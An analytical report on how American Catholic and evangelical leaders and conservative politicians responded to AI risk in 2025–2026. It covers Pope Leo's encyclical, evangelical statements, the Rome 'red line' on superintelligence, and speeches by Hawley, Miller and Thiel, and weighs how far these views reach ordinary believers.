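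Vance went further on May 28, in a speech to graduates of the Air Force Academy. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Roundup*, reports that Vance said he wanted to "endorse" Leo's concerns about AI in warfare. "Decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines," he told the cadets. Leo had written that it is not permissible to entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems, so the two men agreed in substance on this point. Here a leading Republican clearly adopted the human-control argument and credited the Pope. But Vance was speaking about soldiers, and he did not endorse Leo's call for governments to regulate AI companies.

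Interior Secretary Doug Burgum essentially dismissed Leo's warnings as "editorializing", according to Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026). The investor David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, was more careful. He praised Leo for saying that AI must serve human dignity, but asked how people would stop governments with "sweeping power over AI development" from using it to censor, surveil and control citizens. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, said the Pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. The National Catholic Reporter carried both Sacks's and Thiel's replies.

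Sacks's answer is a more serious problem for campaigners than Thiel's. Thiel attacked Leo himself, which will mostly persuade people who already distrusted the Pope. Sacks accepted the premise about dignity and used it against Leo's conclusion. He also redirected the human-control argument at the state, which he presented as the thing people need protection from. American conservatives have distrusted government for much longer than they have worried about AI, and an appeal to dignity alone does not show which danger is greater. To answer Sacks, a campaigner would need a technical argument about how to write the law, explaining why a particular rule would restrain companies without giving officials a new means of control.

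Trump's policy did not move towards Leo's. On September 29, after meeting technology executives at the White House, he announced voluntary safety standards that would let independent auditors assess AI. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, reports that Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "superintelligence", his preferred name for it. He told *Time* that he would not "kill a thing based on phony threats". A day earlier, on a flight back from France, Leo had said that people should take safety concerns about the technology seriously. By then, several Republican candidates had broken with Trump over data centres, but Scanlon connects this with polls showing voters were wary.

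### Conservative Catholics and their institutions

Conservative Catholic institutions mostly welcomed the letter. Archbishop Paul Coakley, whom many news reports described as a conservative when the American bishops elected him their president in 2025, praised it as a reminder that "no technology can replace a child of God" (USCCB, *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*). Bishop Barron complained that people would reduce the letter to AI, but he did not reject what it says about AI.

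*On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion piece by an American who attended the launch, argued that the Church and much of the populist right agree on AI more than most people realise. This is probably true of the family, children and transhumanism. But the title overstates the agreement, because the president was resisting the limits that both the Pope and the populists wanted.

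Other commentators read the letter in terms of Washington politics and made Leo sound partisan without disputing his theology. One commentary that the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, circulated to its readers called Leo "Team Anthropic" because the company's co-founder Christopher Olah had appeared at the launch. Another piece on the institute's site observed that the encyclical never mentions Trump, yet makes recommendations that directly contrast with his administration's embrace of the technology industry.

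Some analysts hoped that Leo's language would replace talk of catastrophe. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites critics who say that a fixation on extinction distracts lawmakers from biased algorithms and lost jobs, and it contrasts Leo's approach with that fixation. This argument is about which problems deserve attention, and it offers no evidence about which words persuade Republicans. Democrats also raise many of the problems it lists more often than Republicans do.

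### What has anyone in Congress done?

A month after the launch, Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, reported that lawmakers in Washington and the states were receiving Leo's call well. The article appeared in the National Catholic Register, which belongs to the conservative Catholic broadcaster EWTN. This judgement came from Catholic policy experts, including Anthony Granado of the bishops' conference. They said the encyclical was coming up in conversations about child safety and labour rules. Such experts know what congressional offices are discussing, but their job includes promoting the Church's teaching there, so they may mistake a staff member's politeness for interest.

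Church bodies promoted the encyclical to Congress. Boston College reported that on June 17, Granado and three theologians briefed congressional staff and others at the Capitol, at an event the Catholic Health Association helped host. The Jesuits' advocacy office sent Congress a guide to the encyclical's policy measures. Its secretary, Chris Kellerman, told America magazine that the guide would spare members from reading the full text, and that he saw a "real hunger" among them for moral guidance. None of this shows that any lawmaker acted on the encyclical.

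The clearest action by a member of Congress came from Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley. He co-led a delegation that met Leo at the Vatican in the summer, then wrote to the heads of eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, to ask how they intended to align their technology with the encyclical. Senator Amy Klobuchar, also a Democrat, welcomed Leo's call to protect children from AI and connected it with the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent that Congress had passed before the encyclical. Scanlon's roundup of officials' reactions quotes no Republican member of Congress.

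In Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, Hale argued that the encyclical was already influencing Vance and Trump. He wrote that within days of its launch, Vance had quoted it to Air Force cadets and Trump had signed an AI order he had earlier shelved. Vance did credit Leo, which supports the first example. For the order, Hale's summary offers only the timing as evidence, and Trump, who had spent the spring attacking Leo, had many other reasons to sign or delay it.

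Elham Tabassi, who directs work on AI at the Brookings Institution, said soon after the encyclical's release that she did not expect it to be "a driver for any sort of legislation", though it might influence important conversations. The briefings and Khanna's letters fit that forecast. Most of this activity comes from people who already agreed with Leo before the encyclical.

### The precedent of the 2015 climate encyclical

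In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical on the environment that called for strong action on climate change. Most Republican politicians opposed such action, so conservative Catholics received conflicting messages from the Pope and their party. Researchers were running surveys at the time, so this episode is the best available guide to how a papal letter can affect American opinion.

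Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, interviewed about 2,750 randomly selected adults by telephone, roughly half before the encyclical's release and half after. Fewer than a quarter had heard of it. Those who had were no more concerned about climate change overall than those who had not, but they were more divided. Liberals who knew of the encyclical were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who knew of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it also considered Francis less credible on climate change, so many of them seem to have resolved the conflict between the Pope and their party by discounting the Pope's view.

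People who hear about an encyclical tend to follow the news closely, and conservatives who follow the news closely were already more sceptical about climate change. The encyclical may therefore have caused less of the division than the study's comparison suggests.

Two other studies are more encouraging. For *The Francis Effect*, Maibach and colleagues (2015) interviewed the same Americans in the spring and again in the autumn, after the encyclical and Francis's visit to the United States. In the autumn, 17% of all respondents and 35% of Catholics said his position had influenced their views on global warming. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and an admirer of Francis might credit him with an opinion they already held. The result is also compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, since liberal and moderate Catholics could account for most of the 35%.

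*Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (Schuldt and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which about 1,200 Americans were asked about the climate. A randomly chosen group saw a photograph of Francis first, and they were more likely to call climate change a moral issue. Because the experiment was randomised, it is better evidence of cause than either of the surveys. It shows that a pope can affect whether people see a problem as moral, at least for a few minutes, though this is a smaller effect than changing what they want the government to do.

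The reaction to Francis's climate letter is only a limited guide to how conservatives respond to Leo's letter on AI. By 2015, Democrats and Republicans had been far apart on climate change for years, and a conservative who agreed with Francis had to break with a settled party position. The parties express similar levels of worry about AI, and Republican politicians disagree among themselves about it. A conservative Catholic can agree with Leo and still have Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon on the same side. That should make the AI letter easier for conservatives to accept than the climate letter was.

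Leo is in a weaker position with this audience than Francis was. PRRI found that 90% of Catholic Republicans viewed Francis favourably in 2015, compared with 67% for Leo in 2026. There was also no Republican president to oppose Francis when his letter came out. If conservative Catholics discounted Francis when he contradicted their party, even though they liked him, they could more easily discount Leo, whom their president has spent months attacking.

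A more recent dispute, over deportation, supports the same conclusion. The essay *Magnifica Humanitas is not so bad for digital minds* compares American Catholics' views with those of their bishops, who voted almost unanimously in November 2025 to oppose indiscriminate mass deportation. In an EWTN/RealClear poll that month, 54% of Catholic voters supported deportation on a broad scale. Among white Catholics, 60% supported it and 26% opposed it.

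## Evangelical statements on AI from 2019 to 2026

American evangelicals have no equivalent of the pope, so leaders who want to take a position on AI sign a statement and hope that pastors will repeat it. The first major statement, in 2019, was mostly advice about using AI well. By 2025, some evangelical leaders opposed any attempt to build machines that were smarter than humans and that nobody could control. AI safety organisations helped them spread that message, but there is little evidence that it has reached ordinary churchgoers.

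### Southern Baptist teaching in 2019 and 2023

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released an Evangelical Statement of Principles on AI in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. The Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, with more than 12 million members. About 65 evangelicals endorsed the statement at first, among them the Convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019).

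The statement has 12 articles, each listing what the signers affirm and what they deny. They affirmed that AI could relieve suffering and help people reason about moral decisions, but denied that its use is "morally neutral" or that humans can pass their moral responsibility to it. Other articles covered medicine, sex, work, war and privacy. The signers condemned the use of AI for sexual pleasure and held that a company can wrong people by exploiting their data even if they gave informed consent.

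Some sympathetic readers wanted more from the statement. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that it was "strong in theology and theory" but weaker on practical problems. Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon, thought it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who build AI. Others found its theology too narrow. Jason Thacker, who led the project, replied in an article for the ERLC that the narrowness was deliberate, because "we were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals".

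In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting passed a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. An ERLC spokesperson called it the first definitive statement on AI by a national denomination, according to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*. The delegates warned that companies often build technology merely for profit and efficiency, gravely harming human dignity. They called on government and industry leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with great care but proposed no particular rule. Such resolutions do not bind Baptist churches, which govern themselves.

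Southern Baptists did not call for alarm in either text. The 2019 signers wrote that "we do not fear what is to come", and the 2023 delegates wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope", meaning confidence that God will bring history to its proper end.

### What the theology implies for AI

The arguments in these statements and the later ones rest mainly on four doctrines. The first is the image of God. Theologians have long disagreed about whether this image consists of human reason, the capacity for relationship with God and other people, or the task of ruling the earth on God's behalf. The first view becomes harder to defend if machines learn to reason well. The 2023 delegates avoided this problem by rejecting any account of humanity that rests "merely in human capacities". They called human worth a "divinely granted ontological status", meaning that it is part of what humans are.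 On this view, as in Leo's argument, no improvement in AI could make it a person's equal. But this is a claim about rank, and it leaves open how dangerous AI might be, since a machine without dignity could still kill people.

Dominion bears more directly on control. In Genesis 1:28, God tells the first humans to fill the earth and rule over its creatures. Evangelicals usually understand this as authority held in trust, which humans have no right to hand to something else. The 2019 signers denied that any technology should "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humanity alone. This gives believers a reason to oppose machines that people willingly put in charge, as well as machines that escape human control. The same verse also supports invention, since people who rule the earth will make tools to do it.

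An engineer who hopes to build a saviour and a lonely man who treats a chatbot as his spiritual authority could both be guilty of idolatry, even if the machine stays under human control. The Vatican also warned against idolatry. Chow (2025) reported in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (*TIME*) that many Christians dislike the religious language Silicon Valley leaders use about building God-like machines.

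The fourth doctrine is that humans cannot delegate moral agency. The 2019 signers wrote that "only humanity will be judged by God", both for its own actions and for those of the tools it makes. An officer who lets a program choose targets remains answerable for the deaths, so he ought to make the decision himself, with enough time and information to refuse. The doctrine also gives believers a reason to oppose legal personhood for AI, since a company might use that status to shift blame onto its product. In December 2026 more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders signed a statement against such personhood, according to WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026).

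Evangelical theology can also make people less worried about superintelligence. The 2019 signers declared that nothing humans create can thwart God's plan or "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". A reader could reasonably conclude that AI will never wipe out the human race. In *AI takeover*, published by Evangelicals Now in September 2026, some Christian scientists in Britain gave related reasons for doubt. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on "a materialist worldview". John Wyatt thought talk of human extinction "overblown", though he expected that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems.

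Christians who believe that God will preserve humanity also believe that he has permitted wars and famines, and they still take precautions such as wearing seat belts. A campaigner can therefore accept that AI will not defeat God's plan and still warn that it could kill a great many people. But an argument that relies on extinction will probably meet more resistance in a church than one about human authority.

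### The May 2025 letter to Trump

On May 21, 2025, a group of Christian leaders addressed *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), an open letter, to President Trump. Two ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, led it. Moore, a public relations executive who heads the Congress of Christian Leaders, had served on Trump's evangelical advisory board during his first campaign. Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed. Fox News counted 18 signers at the time, and others added their names later.

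The letter's signers praised Trump as "the AI President" and said he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence". They also told him that God had positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther. For anyone who knows the Bible well, the phrase also implies a duty, because Mordecai tells Queen Esther that she may have gained her position for such a time when he urges her to risk her life to save the Jews from massacre.

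The signers said that the United States must win the AI race and that there was no alternative. They wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down. They wrote that companies should rapidly develop tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that ...".

The letter's objection is weaker than it may sound, because it concerns machines that are autonomous, smarter than humans and beyond anyone's ability to control. A company could agree with the letter and say that it will have solved control by the time it finishes building its system. The signers did not specify who would judge such a claim. Their main request was for an advisory council, or an existing agency, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, and they did not ask for a law.

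The limit the signers want is also in tension with the AI race. America could win a race to build useful tools without building anything they oppose. But Perrigo wrote in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. Winning that race would mean building something very close to what the letter rejects. The signers didn't explain what America should do if China tried to build an uncontrollable machine first.

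Moore described himself to a reporter as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist", according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. He wanted America to innovate faster than any other country and feared a repeat of the "bad, paranoid policy" that, in his view, had stopped nuclear power in the United States for 30 years. But he also listed "uncontrollable machines" among the risks and wanted the council to include people whose motives were not commercial.

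The letter contains both religious language and talk of risk, though it is sometimes treated as an example of the first replacing the second. The signers cited hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders who had warned of massive human suffering, and named Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The letter does not use the words "dignity" or "image of God". Most of its explicitly religious passages are about Trump's calling or the wisdom of religious traditions. If the letter persuaded any of Trump's supporters, the signers' loyalty to him may have mattered more than their theology.

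Ted Peters, a retired professor at the Graduate Theological Union in California, co-signed the letter but read it as a firmer warning. In *AI and Public Theology* (2025), published on the website Patheos, he interpreted the signers as asking for government guardrails to stop development before a "Frankenstein monster" gets loose.

### The Rome statement and its red line

Five months later, Johnnie Moore joined Christian and Jewish leaders in signing a stronger statement on AI ethics at a summit in Rome that ended on October 22, 2025. The American Security Foundation organised both the summit and the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). The other signers included Anderson, a prominent conservative Catholic; the Orthodox rabbi David Bashevkin; and Walter Kim, president of the National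 Association of Evangelicals, which represents dozens of denominations but not the Southern Baptist Convention.

Unlike the signers of the letter to Trump, the leaders in Rome began from the belief that people are made in the image of God. They inferred from it that all people have inherent dignity and a responsibility to look after the world, and that believers must help ensure AI stays "under human control". Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes much of the statement, which sets out principles of accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. Its signers asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children. Peters's article quotes their call for people to reject AI systems that replace friends, romantic partners or religious authorities.

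The Rome signers also rejected the worship of AI, "no matter its achievements", and set what they called a "moral red line". They wrote that nobody should build superintelligence until people agree that it is safe and can be controlled, and until the public at large wants it. This would allow superintelligence eventually, but it puts the burden of proof on the builders. In the earlier Southern Baptist texts, leaders had mainly asked how people should use whatever AI companies produced, whereas the Rome signers opposed building superintelligence at all, at least for now.

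On the same day, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce existential risk from AI, released its own statement on superintelligence. It demanded a prohibition until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Kim and Moore signed this statement too. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's announcement, quotes Moore calling superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim warned against a rush to build machines "we cannot control".

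Both statements oppose superintelligence unless it is safe, controllable and publicly supported, and they define the term in almost the same words. The language was probably shared, though the similarity alone doesn't show who borrowed from whom. The institute's demand is stricter because someone would have to enforce a prohibition, whereas a moral red line might only require companies to restrain themselves.

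Moore asked for an advisory council in May but supported a prohibition in October, which was a much larger demand. He could fairly say that he had opposed uncontrollable machines all along, and the first sentence of his October remarks repeats the letter almost word for word.

The red line has been less prominent since then. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026) presented the Rome statement to *Wall Street Journal* readers as five principles for the moral architecture of the AI age. *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, which Kim's association published about a follow-up meeting in 2026, also lists the five principles but leaves out superintelligence. The meeting launched the Moral Compass initiative, which will train religious leaders and develop ways to measure whether AI systems respect religious and ethical values. This work may be useful, but a company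 could do well on such measures while building superintelligence.

### Links with AI safety organisations

The Future of Life Institute had also been involved in the letter to Trump. Perrigo reported that its representatives shared the letter with journalists, and the text appeared on the institute's website. Kim's association has interviewed the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, on its podcast, which the National Association of Evangelicals recommends to its members. The Congress of Christian Leaders later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a wider statement from March 2026.

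The Future of Life Institute also offered grants, in a call for proposals that closed in February 2026, to educate particular religious groups about AI and to organise believers at the grassroots. It supports a project, run by a think tank and the group AI and Faith, to write AI curricula for pastors and imams. The project's first stage involves evangelical churches in Southern California as well as mosques, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*.

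Other groups have made similar alliances. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit focused on AI safety, published a letter in November 2025 in which 43 faith leaders, including Kim, asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws. Chris MacKenzie, the nonprofit's vice president of communications, told Chow that some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith", so faith leaders have real influence on them. The Alliance for Secure AI has tried to recruit pastors directly. It tells them that "Pulpits reach where policy can't" on a draft web page for its coalition, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*.

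Michael Toscano, a Catholic at the Institute for Family Studies, and Brad Littlejohn run the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly meeting of religious leaders, academics and policy writers. Chow reported that its members circulated letters against preemption and talked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast.

None of this shows that safety organisations wrote the evangelical statements or bought anyone's support. Moore and Kim may simply have been persuaded, and people who agree about a danger often work together. But the institute was looking for religious allies, so a pastor's signature on one of its statements is weaker evidence of a spontaneous religious movement than it might appear. Opponents could also use the links to safety organisations against the signers. Moore has an advantage with conservatives because he seems to be one of them, and he would lose some of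 it if they came to see him as a spokesman for a secular campaign.

### The Brentwood Statement

Southern Baptist institutions have mostly continued to teach Christians how to use AI. In September 2025 the ERLC published a 39-page guide for church leaders, which advised them to let AI complement human ministry but not replace it, according to Public Square Magazine. The following April, Southern Baptist pastors, professors and officials met at the headquarters of Lifeway, the denomination's publisher, in Brentwood, Tennessee. In June they published the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). Thacker was again the principal drafter, and the presidents of the ERLC and all six Southern Baptist seminaries supported it.

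The drafters told ministers to be open with their churches about any use of AI, check what it produces and never pass off its work as their own. They warned against uploading private information, which would include a church member's account of her divorce. They said AI may help with research and editing but must never replace counselling, mentoring or the personal work of making disciples. They based this limit on the image of God, reasoning that God made people to grow through relationships with him and with one another, so a machine that imitates a pastor cannot do a pastor's work.

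The statement doesn't mention superintelligence or ask for any law. It reassures readers that, because God controls the development of AI, "nothing will be created that surprises Him". The drafters were writing for ministers and referred readers to the texts of 2019 and 2023 for broader ethics, so these omissions don't mean they had rejected the concerns of the Rome signers. Still, this was the most prominent Southern Baptist text on AI in 2026, and the drafters chose to write about ministry. The Baptist Messenger reported that delegates at the Convention's annual meeting that month passed a resolution on the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology.

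The change from advice to opposition therefore came mostly from different people speaking, rather than from a steady shift among evangelical leaders as a whole. Johnnie Moore, Rodriguez and Kim addressed the danger of uncontrolled machines, while the main Southern Baptist institutions concentrated on churches. Russell Moore comes closest to connecting the two. As president of the ERLC in 2019, he released the statement whose signers did not fear the future, although he said at the time that AI kept him awake at night. In September 2026 he published a column in Christianity Today, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, on the AI executives who agree that their systems are almost beyond human control. But Russell Moore has criticized Trump for years, so many of Trump's evangelical supporters are unlikely to accept the warning from him.

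### Do the leaders speak for the pews?

Lifeway's survey of Protestant churchgoers gives some support to the leaders' concerns. The Brentwood drafters cited its finding that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, while 28% were not and 11% were unsure. Concern was 12 percentage points higher among churchgoers with evangelical beliefs than among other churchgoers.

Lifeway's question was about Christianity, so a woman who worries that her pastor's sermons come from ChatGPT would count as concerned even if she has never heard of superintelligence. The survey therefore fits the Brentwood Statement much better than the Rome statement. People with firm evangelical beliefs probably care more about anything that could affect the faith, which may explain the 12-point gap. Lifeway surveyed churchgoers in September 2025, a month before the Rome summit, so the results can't reflect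 the Rome statement.

Practising Christians in Barna's survey used AI frequently, and many would trust it with their spiritual growth, which suggests that churchgoers' views differ somewhat from their leaders'. The Brentwood drafters warned ministers against outsourcing spiritual growth to AI, and the Rome signers rejected AI as a religious authority. Barna's results don't contradict Lifeway's, since people can worry about a technology and still use it every day. But they make it hard to argue that evangelical theology has already persuaded most believers to limit their use of AI.

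Littlejohn told Chow that more and more conservative Christians were realising they disagreed with the administration's accelerationist approach. He may be right, but he organises such people, so he is likely to meet many of them. Chow also described interviews by Nina Lutz, a doctoral student, with 40 faith leaders, many of whom were worried about the rush to build AI. The views of the people who listen to these leaders could be quite different.

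Evangelical leaders have previously taken positions that many of their followers didn't share. In 2006, 86 evangelical leaders signed a call for action on climate change, which other prominent evangelicals publicly opposed. White evangelicals have remained among the Americans least likely to accept that humans are warming the planet. AI is a less partisan subject, but leaders' signatures on statements about it still don't show that their congregations agree.

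Churchgoers may also hear about more ordinary AI risks than those in the warnings their leaders sign. In November 2025, Michael Grayston, a pastor near Austin, Texas, who later became a founding voice of the Alliance for Secure AI's coalition, led a discussion at his church about AI's risks, including teenagers' use of AI companions. He told Chow he feared that a young person in crisis would turn to "my friend AI" and become more and more isolated.

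## Religious and moral arguments on the right for stopping or speeding AI

Evangelical leaders mostly made their case in statements that dozens of people could sign. Some speakers at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, who didn't have to agree on a text, attacked AI developers in much harsher terms. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. Senator Josh Hawley urged them to bring AI under control, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller urged them to stop superintelligence. That same month, in San Francisco lectures on the Antichrist, the investor Peter Thiel argued from the Bible that people who want to stop technology are the greater danger.

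### Hawley and the common man

Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the hero of a Mesopotamian epic, who searches for a way to escape death, finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. Hawley took the story to mean that people are "creatures, not deities", and that their dignity is inseparable from their frailty. He accused Silicon Valley's leaders of resuming Gilgamesh's search, and traced their ambitions to Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

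Hawley inferred that because transhumanists want to overcome the limits ordinary people share, they must despise people who live within them. In his view, farmers and construction workers would have no place in a future "where all is silicon" because they make their living with their bodies. He also argued that technology threatens the common man's liberty. Smartphones and social media had already moved power from ordinary people to technology companies, he said, and AI would move more by putting millions out of work, including 3.5 million truckers. He warned of a caste system in which genetically modified people would rule everyone else.

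Hawley's evidence from Huxley is weak. He quoted Huxley's remark that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings" and concluded that Huxley wanted progress only for an elite. But in the same essay, Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Huxley's support for eugenics is a good reason to distrust him, but listeners learn little from it about the people who run AI companies today.

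Hawley's link between transhumanism and AI is also loose. He said that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", so his argument doesn't require any executive to be a transhumanist. But most of the argument rests on lost jobs and concentrated power, which a listener could object to without knowing about transhumanism. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that champions technological progress, complained that Hawley had portrayed AI as mostly a transhumanist plot.

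Hawley wanted the law to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving and advising on critical medical treatment. He also wanted to let people sue companies that take their data, protect children from chatbots and leave states free to regulate AI. Government inspectors would examine the most advanced systems. Only the inspections bear directly on superintelligence, and he did not say what should happen if an inspector found something alarming.

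In a *WORLD* opinion piece on the conference, columnist Brad Littlejohn distinguished between denouncing an ideology, as Hawley did, and denouncing a technology, which Littlejohn thought people could still steer. Hawley has kept to that distinction. In a 2026 speech to American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, he promised that "the technology will answer to our principles", according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*. In an excerpt published by American Compass, he asked Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant". He used biblical language to ask them to direct AI towards the good of workers and families rather than stop it.

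### Transhumanism as a target

Conservatives with major religious differences can unite in opposing transhumanism. The Vatican's International Theological Commission, a body of theologians who advise the Church on doctrine, rejected it in the study document *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?"), which Patheos' *The Heresies of Today's Technology* recommended to Protestants. According to National Catholic Register's *CNA Explains*, the Church still accepts medical treatment, including gene therapy for sickle cell anaemia, but rejects projects that create embryos by IVF and screen them for desirable traits.

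Attacking transhumanism has drawbacks for campaigners who worry mainly about superintelligence. A devout engineer could build a system that nobody can control, and a company can disown transhumanism without changing its research. Thiel has also answered the charge in Christian terms, telling the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that the orthodox Christian complaint about transhumanism is that it doesn't go far enough, because it would change the body and leave the soul unchanged.

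### Miller's "false god"

Miller calls himself a conservative, and he had noticed that most AI safety campaigners lean left and neglect possible allies on the right. He published his speech as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In his introduction he explained that he had tried to start from the beliefs and values his listeners already held, which is moral reframing. He told them that superintelligence is "a false god" that would ruin five things they cared about.

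| What it would ruin | Miller's argument | How he fitted it to national conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Nobody understands how AI systems work, and a superintelligent one could exterminate humanity | Hardly at all: he cited scientists, company heads and probabilities |
| Education | Students already use AI to cheat, and AI tutors would shape children's beliefs | He said the tutors would teach leftist, secular and "globalist" values |
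| Work | AI would do every job better and learn new ones faster than people could | He compared AI systems to immigrants and said families would end up on welfare |
| Marriage | After an AI partner, no human would seem worth marrying | He defended monogamy and parenthood, and praised a matchmaking app he advises |
| Religion | Developers want AI to meet people's spiritual needs | He quoted Pope Leo and described most developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists" |

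Miller used technocratic risk language only when he discussed survival. He said that most AI safety experts put the chance of doom at 20% or more, and that his own estimate was well over 50%. He then largely dropped the subject. He told the audience that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction because they find it speculative or distant, so he would describe what would happen even if humanity survived.

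Miller has talked publicly about the dangers of AI for ten years, so his judgement that the prospect of extinction doesn't move many people deserves some weight. But he was speaking of people in general, and he didn't test one message against another. He considered the talk "pretty successful" because it drew questions and interest from conservative media, including an interview with Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's *War Room*, who also campaigns against AI. People who choose to attend a session on AI and then ask questions are likely to be interested already.

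The comparison with immigration is the clearest example of what reframing can add. Miller said that Republicans who want strong borders were ignoring an invasion of "alien intelligences" in American data centres. He said these would take people's jobs and "won't assimilate", and that a few of them could become billions. The last point does distinguish AI from earlier technologies, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow. The rest mainly redirects existing hostility to immigrants towards AI, and many people outside his audience would find it repellent.

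Miller wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide through strict regulations and treaties. He answered the objection that China would go ahead anyway by saying that the United States and China were "racing off a cliff". He argued that neither government would be tempted to cheat once both understood that any superintelligence would destroy them. His argument works only if both are convinced, because a government that thought it could control its own system would still have a reason to build one in secret.

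### Objections from AI safety readers

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, had expected to approve of the talk because it addressed conservatives in their own language, but he found that much of it demonised everyone who builds AI, "including much of the AI safety community itself". Miller had said that rationalists were among those who want superintelligence as a new god. The rationalist movement grew up around LessWrong, and its members developed many of the early arguments about AI risk. Sotala thought a conservative who believed Miller would dismiss some of the people who had worked hardest on the problem.

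Miller replied that regulation and treaties aren't enough, and that people must "morally stigmatize anyone associated with building" such systems. He called stigma "the main lever of social power that we have". He thinks that technical safety research often just helps companies look responsible, and that many rationalists are naive about this. Miller thereby conceded part of the objection, since he meant the stigma to cover some of the people Sotala regards as allies.

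Sotala also thought the talk was needlessly partisan. Miller could have told conservatives that even liberals were worried about people's attachment to chatbots, which would have raised the same concern about marriage without treating liberals as the enemy. Sotala disputed Miller's claim that the big AI companies want their users' most intimate relationships to be with machines. He accepted that the claim might fit xAI, which sells a flirtatious companion, but pointed out that other companies train their models to refuse sexual role-play.

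Miller answered that he didn't want AI safety to become a left-wing or right-wing cause either. He would talk about work and marriage to conservatives and about economic inequality to liberals. That makes sense in private conversations, but liberals can also read the published speech, which ends with a warning that lobbyists want to let "our political enemies" summon demons. They might reasonably conclude that the cause belongs to the other party.

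A different objection was that conservatives might support restrictions unrelated to safety. One reader listed complaints made at the conference, such as unemployment, censorship by technology companies, sexual chatbots and damage to children's minds. He argued that laws against these would limit how people use AI but let companies keep developing more powerful systems. He also doubted that nationalists, some of whom want the United States to leave the United Nations, would ever push for joint controls with China. Another reader replied that allies needn't agree about everything, and that he would be happy if conservatives wanted to stop the most dangerous systems for any reason. Most of Hawley's proposals concern jobs, data and children, which supports the first reader's objection, but Miller asked for exactly the ban that some safety campaigners want.

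### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel warns against a worldwide, treaty-backed ban on superintelligence. A Protestant, he gave four private lectures in September 2025 for ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry. Someone leaked the recordings, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures "surprisingly libertarian". He lectured again near the Vatican in March 2026, and he has written two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal.

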